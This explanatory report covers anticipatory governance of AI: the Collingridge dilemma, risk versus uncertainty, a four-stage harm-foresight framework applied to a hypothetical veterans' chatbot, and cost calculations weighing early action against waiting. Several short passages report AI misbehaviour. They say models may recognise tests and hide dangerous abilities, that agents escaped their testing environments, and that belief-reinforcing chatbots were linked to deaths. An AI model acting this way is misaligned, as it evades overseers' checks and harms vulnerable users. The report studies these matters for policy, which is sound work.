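# The anticipatory paradigm in AI: foreseeing and shaping the effects of AI systems

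## What it means to anticipate the effects of AI

Anticipating the effects of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means working out how it could affect people and institutions before it does, and then changing something in response. This may be the system's design, the timing or terms of its release, the law, or the preparations of the people who will deal with the consequences. The usual alternative is reactive assessment, in which people deploy the system, observe its effects, and then correct the system or the rules around it.

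The European Union's AI Act is part of a wider shift from reactive measures to strategies that catch harms early in a system's life, according to *ECHO* (2025), which presents a participatory method for linking AI harms to biases in data and design. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that recent experience with AI and other digital technology has shown that reacting is not enough. But acting early is difficult because a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, a problem scholars call the Collingridge dilemma.

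### Anticipation, foresight, prediction and reaction

Suppose someone leaving for work sees a grey sky. A prediction, or forecast, states what will happen or how probable it is, such as "There is a 30 percent chance of rain this afternoon." Foresight means thinking through several plausible outcomes, such as a downpour, a lunchtime shower, wind too strong for an umbrella, or sunshine, without having to pick one. Anticipation is foresight plus action, which here means packing an umbrella. Someone who only reacts buys an umbrella at the station after getting wet.

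Taking an umbrella can be sensible even if the day stays dry. Suppose carrying it is a nuisance worth 1 and getting soaked is a misery worth 10. If the chance of rain is *p*, leaving the umbrella at home means an average misery of 10*p*, so carrying it is the better choice whenever *p* is above one in ten. At 30 percent, the walker is right to carry it every day, even though it goes unused on about seven days in ten. The analogy is imperfect because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, whereas people who foresee a harm from an AI system can often prevent it. Their foresight is then the reason the harm doesn't appear.

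Market traders make much the same distinction. Nerlich (2014), in *Anticipation and prediction*, a short history of these words, quotes a trader who defines anticipation as "being READY for what might possibly happen", rather than believing that something will happen. Academic usage is less settled. *Anticipatory governance for social-ecological resilience*, which looks at how organizations prepare for changes in ecosystems, found conflicting understandings of the term and no unified definition. The main disagreement is over whether anticipation includes action. Boggio (2024), in *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science*, defines anticipation at its most general as the practice of contemplating future benefits and harms. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, argue that it must include action, and that without action it is "merely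 a foresight exercise". The stricter definition is more useful for AI because it identifies a failure that the looser one would miss. Katzman and colleagues report that computer scientists who do mention the possible harms of their work rarely carry out, or even discuss, any way of reducing them.

Precaution differs from anticipation. In everyday speech, any safeguard is a precaution, including an umbrella. In policy, the word usually refers to the principle that where serious harm is possible, a lack of proof does not justify leaving people unprotected. Applied very strictly, this principle would keep a walker who expects rain indoors until the sky cleared. The walker could also carry an umbrella, keep dry socks at the office, or decide that a little rain is tolerable and change only their shoes. Anticipation, as Boggio defines it, also covers benefits, as when a gardener who foresees rain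 puts out a barrel to collect the water.

### Risk and uncertainty

The umbrella calculation worked only because *p* was known, and often it is not. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, a distinction that most later writers use. An insurer who knows how many houses burn down each year faces risk, but a health service about to offer the first chatbot of its kind to people in distress faces, at least in part, uncertainty, because it has no earlier launches to count.

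Under Knight's kind of uncertainty, people can at least list the possible events. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for frontier AI (the most capable systems), borrows John Kay and Mervyn King's term "radical uncertainty" for the worse case, in which the list is incomplete because no one has thought of some of the possible events. The paper argues that frontier AI presents both kinds of uncertainty, so even perfect probabilities for every harm on the list would leave some harms out.

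*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) criticizes laws like the EU's AI Act, which sort uses of AI into tiers from "minimal" to "unacceptable" risk. It argues that such laws identify harms, but that it is unclear how anyone would calculate their probability. Where a system's effects in context are both unseen and hard to predict, it considers "unknown unknowns" a more honest label than "risks". That seems right for new systems in new settings, but the argument can be taken too far. Most systems have some effects that people can only imagine and others that they can measure, such as how often a speech recognizer mishears people with a given accent.

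A planner can prepare without probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), on AI that would match people across most mental work, recommends that planners spend less effort debating precise probabilities and more on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to cope with, especially those nobody has prepared for. This is partly because tools built for a difficult future often work in an easier one. The advice is sound up to a point, but preparation costs money, and a planner who can afford three plans out of ten needs some sense of which scenarios are likelier, which tends to mean using rough probabilities. The same work also recommends combining forecasts with scenario planning.

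### Where the idea came from

One root of anticipation is futures studies, which the German philosopher Ossip Flechtheim founded. Boggio reports that the field's early members cared less about forecasting the future than about adjusting course toward a desirable one. In the United States, the idea entered government as technology assessment. In *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, Congress declared it essential that the consequences of technology "be anticipated, understood, and considered" in public policy, and created an Office of Technology Assessment to provide "early indications" of probable effects, good and bad. The Office advised Congress through studies that committee chairmen, its board or its director could start, but it had no authority over what anyone built.

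People have long disagreed about whether a technology's effects can be foreseen. *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?* (Guston, 2012) illustrates the disagreement with two chemists, Michael Polanyi and Frederick Soddy. In January 1945, Polanyi was on a BBC radio panel that took a listener's question about relativity, and he later recalled that none of the panel could think of a technical use for the theory. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. Polanyi concluded that science moves by unpredictable steps and that nobody can steer it. Soddy, who had studied radioactivity with Ernest Rutherford, was using the phrase "atomic energy" by 1903. In 1914 he warned his students that research could serve evil as well as good, although he had no idea what mechanism would release the energy.

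Guston argues that Polanyi asked for too much. People can steer research without predicting its results if they see enough pieces of the puzzle to ask what happens if the picture turns out to be dangerous. A few orange and black pieces, for example, might make a pumpkin or a tiger. The argument is good, but the example of Soddy makes it look stronger than it is. Soddy looks farsighted because the atomic bomb was built, and the story leaves out any scientists who warned of dangers that never came. His foresight also achieved very little, since he failed to convince the public and his scientific colleagues did not take the technical warning seriously.

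Anticipatory governance is an attempt to give foresight some influence over decisions. Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008), in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, described it as an ability to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape" the issues that emerging technologies present (quoted in Selin, *Negotiating Plausibility*, 2014). David Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines it as a capacity, spread broadly through society, to act on many kinds of input and manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Arizona State University's center for the study of nanotechnology in society (CNS-ASU) divided the work into foresight about plausible futures, engagement with the public, and integration, or bringing social scientists and humanists into contact with laboratory research. By Guston's account, two American centers shared only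 about $25 million over ten years, and research on social and ethical questions received less than one percent of federal spending on nanotechnology.

In their 2013 article *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation*, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten made anticipation part of a broader program, along with reflexivity (researchers examining their own assumptions), inclusion of the public, and responsiveness (the ability to change course based on what people learn). Responsiveness matters most for anticipation, because a laboratory gains little from foreseeing where its work is headed if it cannot change course.

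Philosophers have also asked how to judge a device that does not exist yet. Deborah Johnson wrote about "anticipatory ethics" for software agents in 2011, and Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, compared two ways of coping with the uncertainty. In the generic approach, ethicists consider only features that nearly any version of the technology will have. For example, people knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, whatever the reactor design. In the forecasting approach, ethicists examine particular devices and uses that might be developed, such as nanoparticles that deliver drugs inside the body. This catches more issues, but some of the effort goes into things nobody ever builds. Brey prefers the forecasting approach as long as the forecasts are reasonably reliable. He also warns against confusing the controversies a technology will provoke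 with the ethical problems it raises, because the public can overlook a serious problem inside an opaque machine and argue fiercely about an imaginary one.

In a companion article, *Anticipating ethical issues in emerging IT* (2012), Brey asked separate questions about the technology, the artifacts people make with it, and their applications. For today's AI, these could be a language model, a chatbot built on it, and the chatbot's use in mental health care. Different people control each level, so ethical problems at different levels may need different remedies.

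Researchers have since applied anticipatory governance to AI. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) proposes it for AI in nuclear power and points to Fukushima, where engineers fixed the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began. The choices nuclear operators make about AI now could likewise have effects that appear only later. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a two-round study in mid-2024 that asked 29 European AI experts how to keep the EU's rules fit for the future. The experts disagreed about much, but they agreed that implementation and enforcement would matter more than the laws' original scope or technical detail, so foresight during drafting has limited effect unless people keep acting on it afterward.

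### People who anticipate AI, and AI that anticipates

Anticipation can mean people foreseeing the effects of AI, but researchers also use the word for an AI system computing what may follow from its own actions. Rovatsos, in *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes anticipation by designers at design time from anticipation by the system at runtime, while it operates.

AlphaGo, the program that reached human-level play at the board game Go, involved anticipation by both the program and its designers. The designers trained it on 30 million positions from games between human experts and then had it play millions of games against itself. During a game, the program evaluated a move by estimating the quality of the positions likely to result from it. The designers' anticipation concerned whether the human games were representative of expert play, whether the self-play covered enough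 situations, and whether good results against test opponents meant that the program was ready for a champion.

Rovatsos hypothesizes that designers may rely on a machine's predictions instead of predicting its behavior themselves, because they assume that a system that reasons well needs no separate prediction. A simple example of the problem is a hotel safe that sounds an alarm when someone enters the wrong code, even if the safe is empty. Its program has no variable for whether the safe contains anything, and more computation would not make up for the designers' omission.

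The two senses share a goal. *Anticipatory Thinking* (2019) proposes that an AI system, once it has a plan, should search the plan for weaknesses and modify it, instead of predicting a single correct outcome. *The Anticipatory Paradigm* (2023) uses the term in this machine sense. But a system can protect its own plan well and still do harm that its designers never considered, for instance because the plan was bad for the people around it.

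### Four stages and a chatbot for veterans

Katzman and colleagues divide human anticipation into four stages: planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. They derived these stages from a review of futures studies, safety engineering and anticipatory governance, so the framework summarizes what those fields recommend. They do not report testing whether teams that follow it cause less harm.

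In their hypothetical worked example, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a backlog of veterans waiting to see a counselor and proposes a pilot program that would give them a mental-health chatbot app, built on a large language model, to use while they wait.

Planning comes before anyone imagines harms. The VA decides who takes part, where to draw the system's boundary, which kinds of outcome count, what methods to use, and how it will respond to what it learns. Katzman and colleagues think practitioners often overlook this stage, and their example suggests why it matters. A group of engineers considering "the chatbot" will mostly look for wrong answers and software faults. If the group includes transgender veterans and social scientists, and studies VA mental health care as a whole, it will notice other harms.

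In the foresight stage, participants work out what those harms might be by combining red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, with workshops for users. The chatbot might exclude some veterans because of their identity, or respond inadequately on sensitive topics. Veterans might come to depend on it and participate less in counseling with human staff. VA managers might cite heavy use of the chatbot as a reason to cut in-person services. This last harm becomes more likely as the app becomes more popular, and testing the chatbot's answers would not reveal it.

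In action and governance, the VA responds to the effects it has anticipated. Veterans help design how the chatbot responds, but much of the work is outside the software. The VA trains its staff alongside the app, commits not to use the app to save money, and sets data protections that would hold up in a different political climate, for example if abortion became illegal. It also has to decide what happens when a veteran seems to be in danger. It could contact the police or offer a form of support that veterans have defined. Either could go badly, which is a reason to debate them before the first emergency. The resulting protocol covers notifying VA hospitals, and an outside advisory body oversees it. If the team cannot reduce the risk to a satisfactory level, Katzman and colleagues want it to consider not deploying the chatbot at all. This precautionary response is one of several.

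The VA then evaluates both the chatbot and the foresight process. It tracks whether the app complemented or disrupted its other services, and whether underserved groups gained or lost access to care. It also asks which foresight methods found real harms and which only gave the appearance of foresight. Accuracy is the wrong test of the process, because if the VA's commitment kept the counselors in their jobs, the forecast that they would lose them was false even though the process succeeded.

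Without any of this, the VA would check that the same chatbot runs, launch it, and wait for evidence. The chatbot is imaginary, so the timings below are rough guesses at when the VA would learn each lesson.

| Possible harm | When a reactive assessment would learn of it | The position by then |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot mishandles an emergency | At the first reported incident, perhaps within days | A veteran has already come to harm |
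| Some groups get poor answers and stop using it | After months, and only if the VA records who leaves and why | Those veterans have waited without support |
| Veterans rely on the app and drop out of counseling | After several months of attendance figures | Habits have formed, and the cause is hard to establish |
| Managers use the app to justify cuts | At the next budget, or later | Counselors have left and the VA must recruit again |
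| A change in the law makes stored conversations dangerous | When someone demands the records | The conversations already exist |

Reactive assessment would show how often each failure occurs, whereas the workshops could only identify failures that might occur. It would also reveal harms that no participant had thought of. The four-stage process relies on reactive assessment for this information, so its action stage includes monitoring and user feedback. Assessment before launch offers no guarantees either. Katzman (2025), in *Governing AI Proactively*, draws on earlier scholarship to argue that companies tend to restrict their risk assessments to foreseeable problems that are cheap to fix and do not reduce profits, so the effects on many communities go unrecorded until the harm is done.

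Some evidence can also be collected only if someone thinks of the question in time. If attendance at counseling falls after launch, the app may be responsible, or the backlog may have discouraged people. If the VA foresees this drop, it can offer the app to half of the waiting list at first and compare the two halves, which it can't do once every waiting veteran has the app.

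## Why act before the evidence is complete, and when to wait

The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

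Cars are an example. When few people owned one, a government could have imposed almost any rule on engines at little cost, but it had no reason to. Scientists did not discover until the 1950s that exhaust was causing smog in Los Angeles, and by then the city depended on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson's review of some forty years of regulation, describes the usual result: "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first" and clean them up afterward.

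Collingridge also proposed ways of living with the dilemma that did not depend on better forecasts, as Genus and Stirling (2018) point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Many people who cite the dilemma leave these out. He argued that society should keep several technical options open and prefer the ones whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialized infrastructure, because people discover the mistake only after they have spent the money. AI is a mixed case by these standards. A company can change a chatbot's behavior for all its users with one update, but the data centers behind the chatbot are large, expensive and specialized. Collingridge also thought that competition narrows the options because rivals race along one path instead of looking for others, which describes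 the AI industry fairly well.

The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. Parson finds that regulators have done well with inventions that cause harm in a familiar way, such as a radically new engine that emits pollutants chemists already understand. They have also done well in aviation and nuclear power, where nobody can calculate the risk of a rare disaster precisely, but competent organizations run standardized equipment with several layers of protection. They have struggled when the mechanism of harm was new to science, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and when the harm depended on how people chose to use a product, as with smartphones. Parson lists AI among the technologies so diffuse that rules for them can easily be mistargeted.

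Regulators should probably decide whether to act early for each kind of AI system, rather than for AI as a whole. Employment law already recognizes the harm done by a hiring tool that favors men, so they have little reason to wait. A companion chatbot that changes how teenagers make friends may do harm in ways researchers are still working out, and an early rule would be more of a guess.

### The evidence dilemma

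Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the AI version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm, but those who act too early may entrench measures that do not work.

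Collingridge worried mainly that technologies become entrenched, but rules also become entrenched. If a licensing scheme uses the wrong measurement, inspectors, consultants and licensed firms soon have reasons to defend it. One such mistake is to regulate models only by the amount of computation used to train them. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and Xavier (2026) concludes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that rules tied only to training scale are likely to be incomplete.

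The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) explains why the evidence lags. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. A model may have memorized the answers to a public test. Leading models score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, so those tests can no longer be used to determine which model is more capable. Some models may recognize when they are being tested and could hide a dangerous ability. In Collingridge's account, people learn about a technology simply by using it, but waiting does not remove these obstacles.

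The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its remedies include harder tests in realistic environments, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release, all of which someone must fund or require. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was blunter at the launch, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He was making a political appeal, whereas the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

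### Lazar's four conditions in late 2026

Lazar argued in April 2025 that anticipation is especially appropriate when a technology is progressing rapidly, discoveries could soon be in wide use, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence those outcomes beforehand. Fast progress and rapid adoption leave little time for correction. A wide range of outcomes raises the stakes, and foresight has no practical use if people can't act on it. Events since then support some of these conditions better than others.

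Progress has been rapid. The United Nations panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. It also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows 3 to 8 times in a year, and 11 to 64 times in the two years a legislature might take to pass a law. In July 2026 the panel wrote that if the trend continued, agents would soon complete tasks that take human programmers days. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

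Lazar admits that his claim of a short gap between research and use is contentious. He argues that the companies behind frontier AI can reach billions of people with an update because they already supply the software everyone else runs. PageRank, the Google founders' method for ranking web pages, took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, new research on predicting which links people would click could go from a conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. Individuals have taken up AI at a similar speed, and the United Nations panel counts more than a billion weekly users of conversational AI. Firms have moved more slowly. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) cite OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025.

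The length of the gap therefore depends on the harm. A person needs only access to a chatbot to write scams with it or come to depend on it emotionally. Large job losses require employers to reorganize their work first. In late 2026, Lazar's condition holds for fraud, deepfakes, cyberattacks and emotional dependence, but only partly for harms that reach people through institutions.

The range of possible outcomes remains wide. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. The United Nations panel reports a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 percent among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages in Danish data. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK Parliament, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks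 are and how likely they are. A wide range of outcomes alone does not favor early action, because the potential benefits are also large and a clumsy restriction could forfeit them.

AI can be made safer, but few people are in a position to do it. Lazar contrasts AI, which developers can design to behave differently, with cloning and nanotechnology, where ethicists could advise on whether to proceed but could rarely adjust the product. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 without waiting for an attack, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Private companies produced 91 percent of notable models that year, and the United Nations panel observes that developers set their own risk thresholds without outside verification. Most governments lack the expertise to assess the leading models.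 Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. They cannot take the weights back, so their main chance to prevent misuse comes before release.

Lazar's main example of successful early action is discrimination by machine-learning systems that help make decisions about people. Researchers showed early on that carelessly built systems would be biased, proposed remedies and campaigned against the worst uses. The damage so far has been smaller than readers of their work might have feared, and Lazar gives the researchers much of the credit. They probably deserve some of it, but slow adoption would also have kept the damage down, and he offers no comparison to separate the two explanations.

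Lazar acknowledges that some warnings failed, such as the predictions that recommendation algorithms would inevitably trap people in filter bubbles and that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions on its own. Both assumed that a technology's properties determine its effects. He would rather ask what a plausible new capability would make more likely, given present institutions, and he calls this limit the technological horizon. This also lets him answer critics who say that worrying about powerful AI helps companies advertise it, because saying what would follow if a capability arrived is not predicting that it will arrive.

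### What waiting costs

A small calculation with invented numbers shows where people disagree. Suppose that acting now costs 10 and prevents a harm of 100 that has a probability of 0.2. Waiting costs nothing unless the harm begins. If it does begin, a correction costs 15 and averts only a share *r* of the harm. The expected cost of waiting is then

0.2 × (15 + 100(1 − *r*)) = 3 + 20(1 − *r*).

Acting now is better when the average loss from waiting is more than 10, which happens when *r*, the share of the harm that a late correction would avert, is below 0.65. If a late correction would avert 90 percent of the harm, the average loss from waiting is 5, so waiting is better. If it would avert only 40 percent, the average loss is 15, so acting now is better.

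Collingridge's dilemma amounts to the claim that *r* falls as a technology spreads. Guterres made a similar point when he said that "the cost of waiting is rising", in a statement the United Nations published with the panel's report. But whether to act now or wait also depends on the other numbers. Each row below changes only one assumption.

| Changed assumption | Acting now is better if late correction averts less than |
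|---|---|
| None | 65% of the harm |
| The harm has a probability of 0.1 | 15% |
| The harm has a probability of 0.5 | 95% |
| The harm is 1,000 | 96.5% |
| Acting now costs 20 | 15% |
| Acting now prevents only 60% of the harm | 25% |
| If the danger proves unreal, people can drop the measure after spending 4 | 89% |

With the original costs, acting now is never worthwhile if the probability is below about 9 percent, even when late correction is useless. The row in which early action prevents only 60 percent of the harm represents the ineffective measures that Bengio and colleagues warn about. The last row quantifies Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions. A measure that is easy to abandon can be worth taking even when late correction would work fairly well.

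Parson reaches a similar conclusion about law. Officials who adopt controls early have incomplete knowledge, so they need the power to tighten, loosen or redirect those controls later. He acknowledges that this has a political drawback, because it moves some authority from elected legislatures to technical agencies.

The calculation treats a one-in-five chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 20. That is reasonable for an insurer with thousands of policies, whose good and bad years average out, but it is a poor guide to a loss that would end the company, or the society, because there would be no later years to average over.

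### The case for trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, would have said that acting now costs much more than 10. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that a society usually becomes safer by taking risks, making mistakes and learning to recover from them. He defined anticipation as control "by a central mind" that tries to prevent dangers before they do damage, and resilience as the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear (quoted in *Resilience vs. Anticipation*, 2007). Anticipation in this report is broader and includes many people preparing for many futures, but his criticism still applies wherever an authority bans or delays something because of a forecast.

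Wildavsky argued, in Contemporary Thinkers' summary, that banning a chemical with very low toxicity and a long record of use may push people toward a replacement that nobody knows much about. He also argued that a government that requires today's safest practice prevents the experiments that would discover a safer one. Finally, he held that wealth protects people because it buys better food, medical care and safer neighborhoods, so a costly rule has to save more lives than it takes by making people poorer. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, says many expensive American regulations fail this test.

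Precautions can kill. Parson reports that radiation from the Fukushima accident will cause almost no deaths among the public, while disruption from the evacuation killed about fifty ill and elderly people. But Parson also credits the evacuation with keeping radiation doses low, so these figures do not show that it was wrong.

The argument about substitutes applies well to AI. Suppose a regulator kept every mental-health chatbot off the market until its maker proved it safe. Some people waiting for a counselor would confide in a general-purpose chatbot not designed for counseling. According to the United Nations panel, about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly already concern health or wellness.

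Wildavsky still agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had argued in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that people would have to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover" if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe. The dispute is then about how many of AI's possible harms are of this kind.

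Trial and error works when people notice a mistake, can trace its cause, and can fix it before it does much more damage. A company's chatbot that gives bad tax advice meets these conditions reasonably well. The faulty version may reach every user at once, but the company can withdraw it just as quickly. A downloadable model that helps attackers break into hospital computer systems does not meet the conditions, because nobody can withdraw it. Some harms fall between these cases. The United Nations panel reports that chatbots which reinforce whatever their users believe have been linked to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. The company can correct the chatbot for its next user, but it cannot undo a death.

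### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society will usually have time to correct its mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, their adoption, and their diffusion through the economy. Methods may improve every month, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades because organizations change slowly. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. In fields where errors are dangerous, caution slows adoption further, often for good reason. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

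They still want governments to reduce uncertainty through research and reporting, and to build resilience. They also want strong defenses at the points where attacks arrive, such as email filters, which can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few organizations because the restriction would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. If they are right, drastic early action does more harm than its supporters assume and weakens the people who would have to correct problems later.

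Their later writing narrows the disagreement. In a guide from September 2025, they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. That November they published a list of common ground with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress. Both groups supported transparency, auditing and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

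The United Nations panel's findings support much of the case for slow diffusion. Access to AI does not by itself create economic value, and firms face high initial costs, uncertain returns and resistance from staff. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and it prevented blindness because an existing care network provided follow-up treatment. The rapid progress of 2026 does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is mainly about how fast institutions absorb AI rather than how fast it improves.

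But average adoption is the wrong measure for some dangers. If a hundred thousand firms take ten years to adopt a tool and one criminal gang takes a week, the firms' delay doesn't protect the gang's victims. Lazar expects diffusion to be jagged in this way, with long delays in some areas and almost none in others. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will use the same tools, but nobody yet knows which side will gain more. Bengio and colleagues call that question unresolved for cyberattacks.

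### How much evidence is enough

There is a separate dispute about how much proof a government should have before it makes a rule. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025), published in *Science*, argues that evidence should guide policy and that policy should help produce evidence. It recommends incentives for testing models before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, monitoring for harm after release, and legal protection for independent researchers who look for flaws.

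In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that if officials demand strong proof before any regulation, they will systematically neglect some risks, especially those that are hard to study. Calls for more evidence can also be a way to delay regulation, as they were for tobacco interests in the 1960s and fossil-fuel interests in the 1980s. The paper proposes fifteen regulatory goals to help people identify, study and debate the risks of AI.

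The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both call for early rules to gather information. They differ in emphasis and over who bears the burden of proof while that information is missing. Casper and his coauthors rightly point out that a company has little reason to look for harm if it can postpone regulation by not looking. This is a strong argument for making companies test and disclose, and a weaker one for restricting their products, because missing evidence does not show that a product is dangerous.

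Their historical examples also all involve real dangers. Parson describes cases in which the feared disaster did not occur. A few scientists feared that new particle colliders might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Experts assessed the idea, the experiments went ahead, and nothing happened. In the 1970s, biologists paused some early experiments in combining DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules, again without disaster. Parson concedes that nobody can be sure whether this was due to good management or luck. Public funding and a small, close-knit group of researchers also made the pause easier to arrange than one across a competitive global industry would be.

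The earlier calculation shows why both sides can support testing. Suppose a test costs 1 and reliably shows, in time, whether the harm is coming. People always run the test but take the precaution only in the one case in five where they need it, so the expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. Acting immediately costs 10. If the test misses a quarter of real dangers and late correction averts 40 percent of the harm, the expected cost is still only 6.25, compared with 15 for simply waiting. These figures assume no false alarms and enough time between the warning and the harm to take the precaution. They also assume that the system behaves in the test as it will in use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish testing from use.

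Xavier applies this kind of reasoning to public bodies. Under the framework, they would sort their uses of AI partly by how reversible an error would be, agree in advance on thresholds that trigger stricter controls, and review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework.

People who hold these different positions worked from shared evidence on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were in its writing group, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers.

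### When nobody knows the probability

The calculation requires a probability, and for new dangers there may be no reliable estimate. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé discussed this problem in December 2026, after AI agents from several leading companies had escaped their testing environments. They note that experts may know AI can help with certain cyber tasks but not how much more frequent or severe attacks on an economy will become.

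Three researchers developed *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The guide proposes that governments rely less on predicting the probability and impact of each harm. Instead, they could make society less vulnerable, limit how far a harm spreads, and preserve their ability to adapt as knowledge improves. In the calculation, they would work on the size of the harm and on *r*, which they can influence without knowing the probability.

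This can also work because one measure may protect against several threats. Suppose a hospital could lose its computers to any of five independent threats, such as an AI-assisted attack, ordinary ransomware or a flood. Each has a probability of 5 percent, and losing the computers would cost 100. A measure that costs 10 and stops only one threat saves about 5 on average, so it is not worth buying. Offline backups and practice in working on paper help against all five. The chance that at least one threat strikes is about 23 percent, so if these preparations also cost 10 and halve the damage, they save a little over 11 on average. The hospital does not need to know which threat is most likely, but it does need a rough idea of whether the total risk is large enough to justify the preparations.

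The size of a possible loss can be easier to estimate than its probability. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. A government could use such an estimate to see where a disaster would cost most, and so where reducing vulnerability would help most, even without knowing how likely the disaster was.

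Resilience has also become a political position. In September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, called on countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). Building resilience still means acting early, since a hospital has to make its backups before an attack, so anticipation and resilience are less sharply opposed than Wildavsky made them. Resilience does little against irreversible harm, which he and Weiner treated as an exception. It can also shift the cost of a risk away from whoever created it, as when a hospital buys extra protection because a developer released a dangerous model. The United Nations panel finds that the countries of the global South, where resilience is limited, are disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI.

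## Listing possible harms while a system is being designed

Designers of an AI system need a list of specific possible harms to decide what data to collect, what the software should refuse to do and who may use it. Many templates exist for writing such a list. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a paper on responsible AI (RAI), mentions one from Microsoft for pre-release product reviews and another that researchers designed with practitioners and compliance experts.

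There is less evidence about whether the templates work. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study in which teams filled in one of three prominent templates for an imaginary video chatbot, which in one version interviewed job candidates. The study concluded that the templates could help people imagine and reduce harms, but noted that researchers had done little to test them.

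### From a description to a response

Suppose a team is building a toxicity classifier, software that labels messages as abusive or acceptable. This example and most of the uses and harms below come from *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), a study of people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model.

The team first describes the system and its intended use. A description like "detects toxic text" is too short, because it leaves out what happens to the text after it is detected. A classifier that holds a comment until a moderator has read it can do less damage than one that deletes the comment, even if the code is the same.

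Next, the team lists the ways people might use the classifier, including ways the team would not want. The intended use is to help a website's moderators find abuse, but a human resources department might run it on job applicants, and a hate group might use it for recruiting.

For each use, the team lists the people affected. The people who operate the software are easy to remember, but it also affects people who may never see it, such as rejected applicants. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, give the example of academics whom students rate on a website, and suggest considering how vulnerable each group is and how much control it has over the system.

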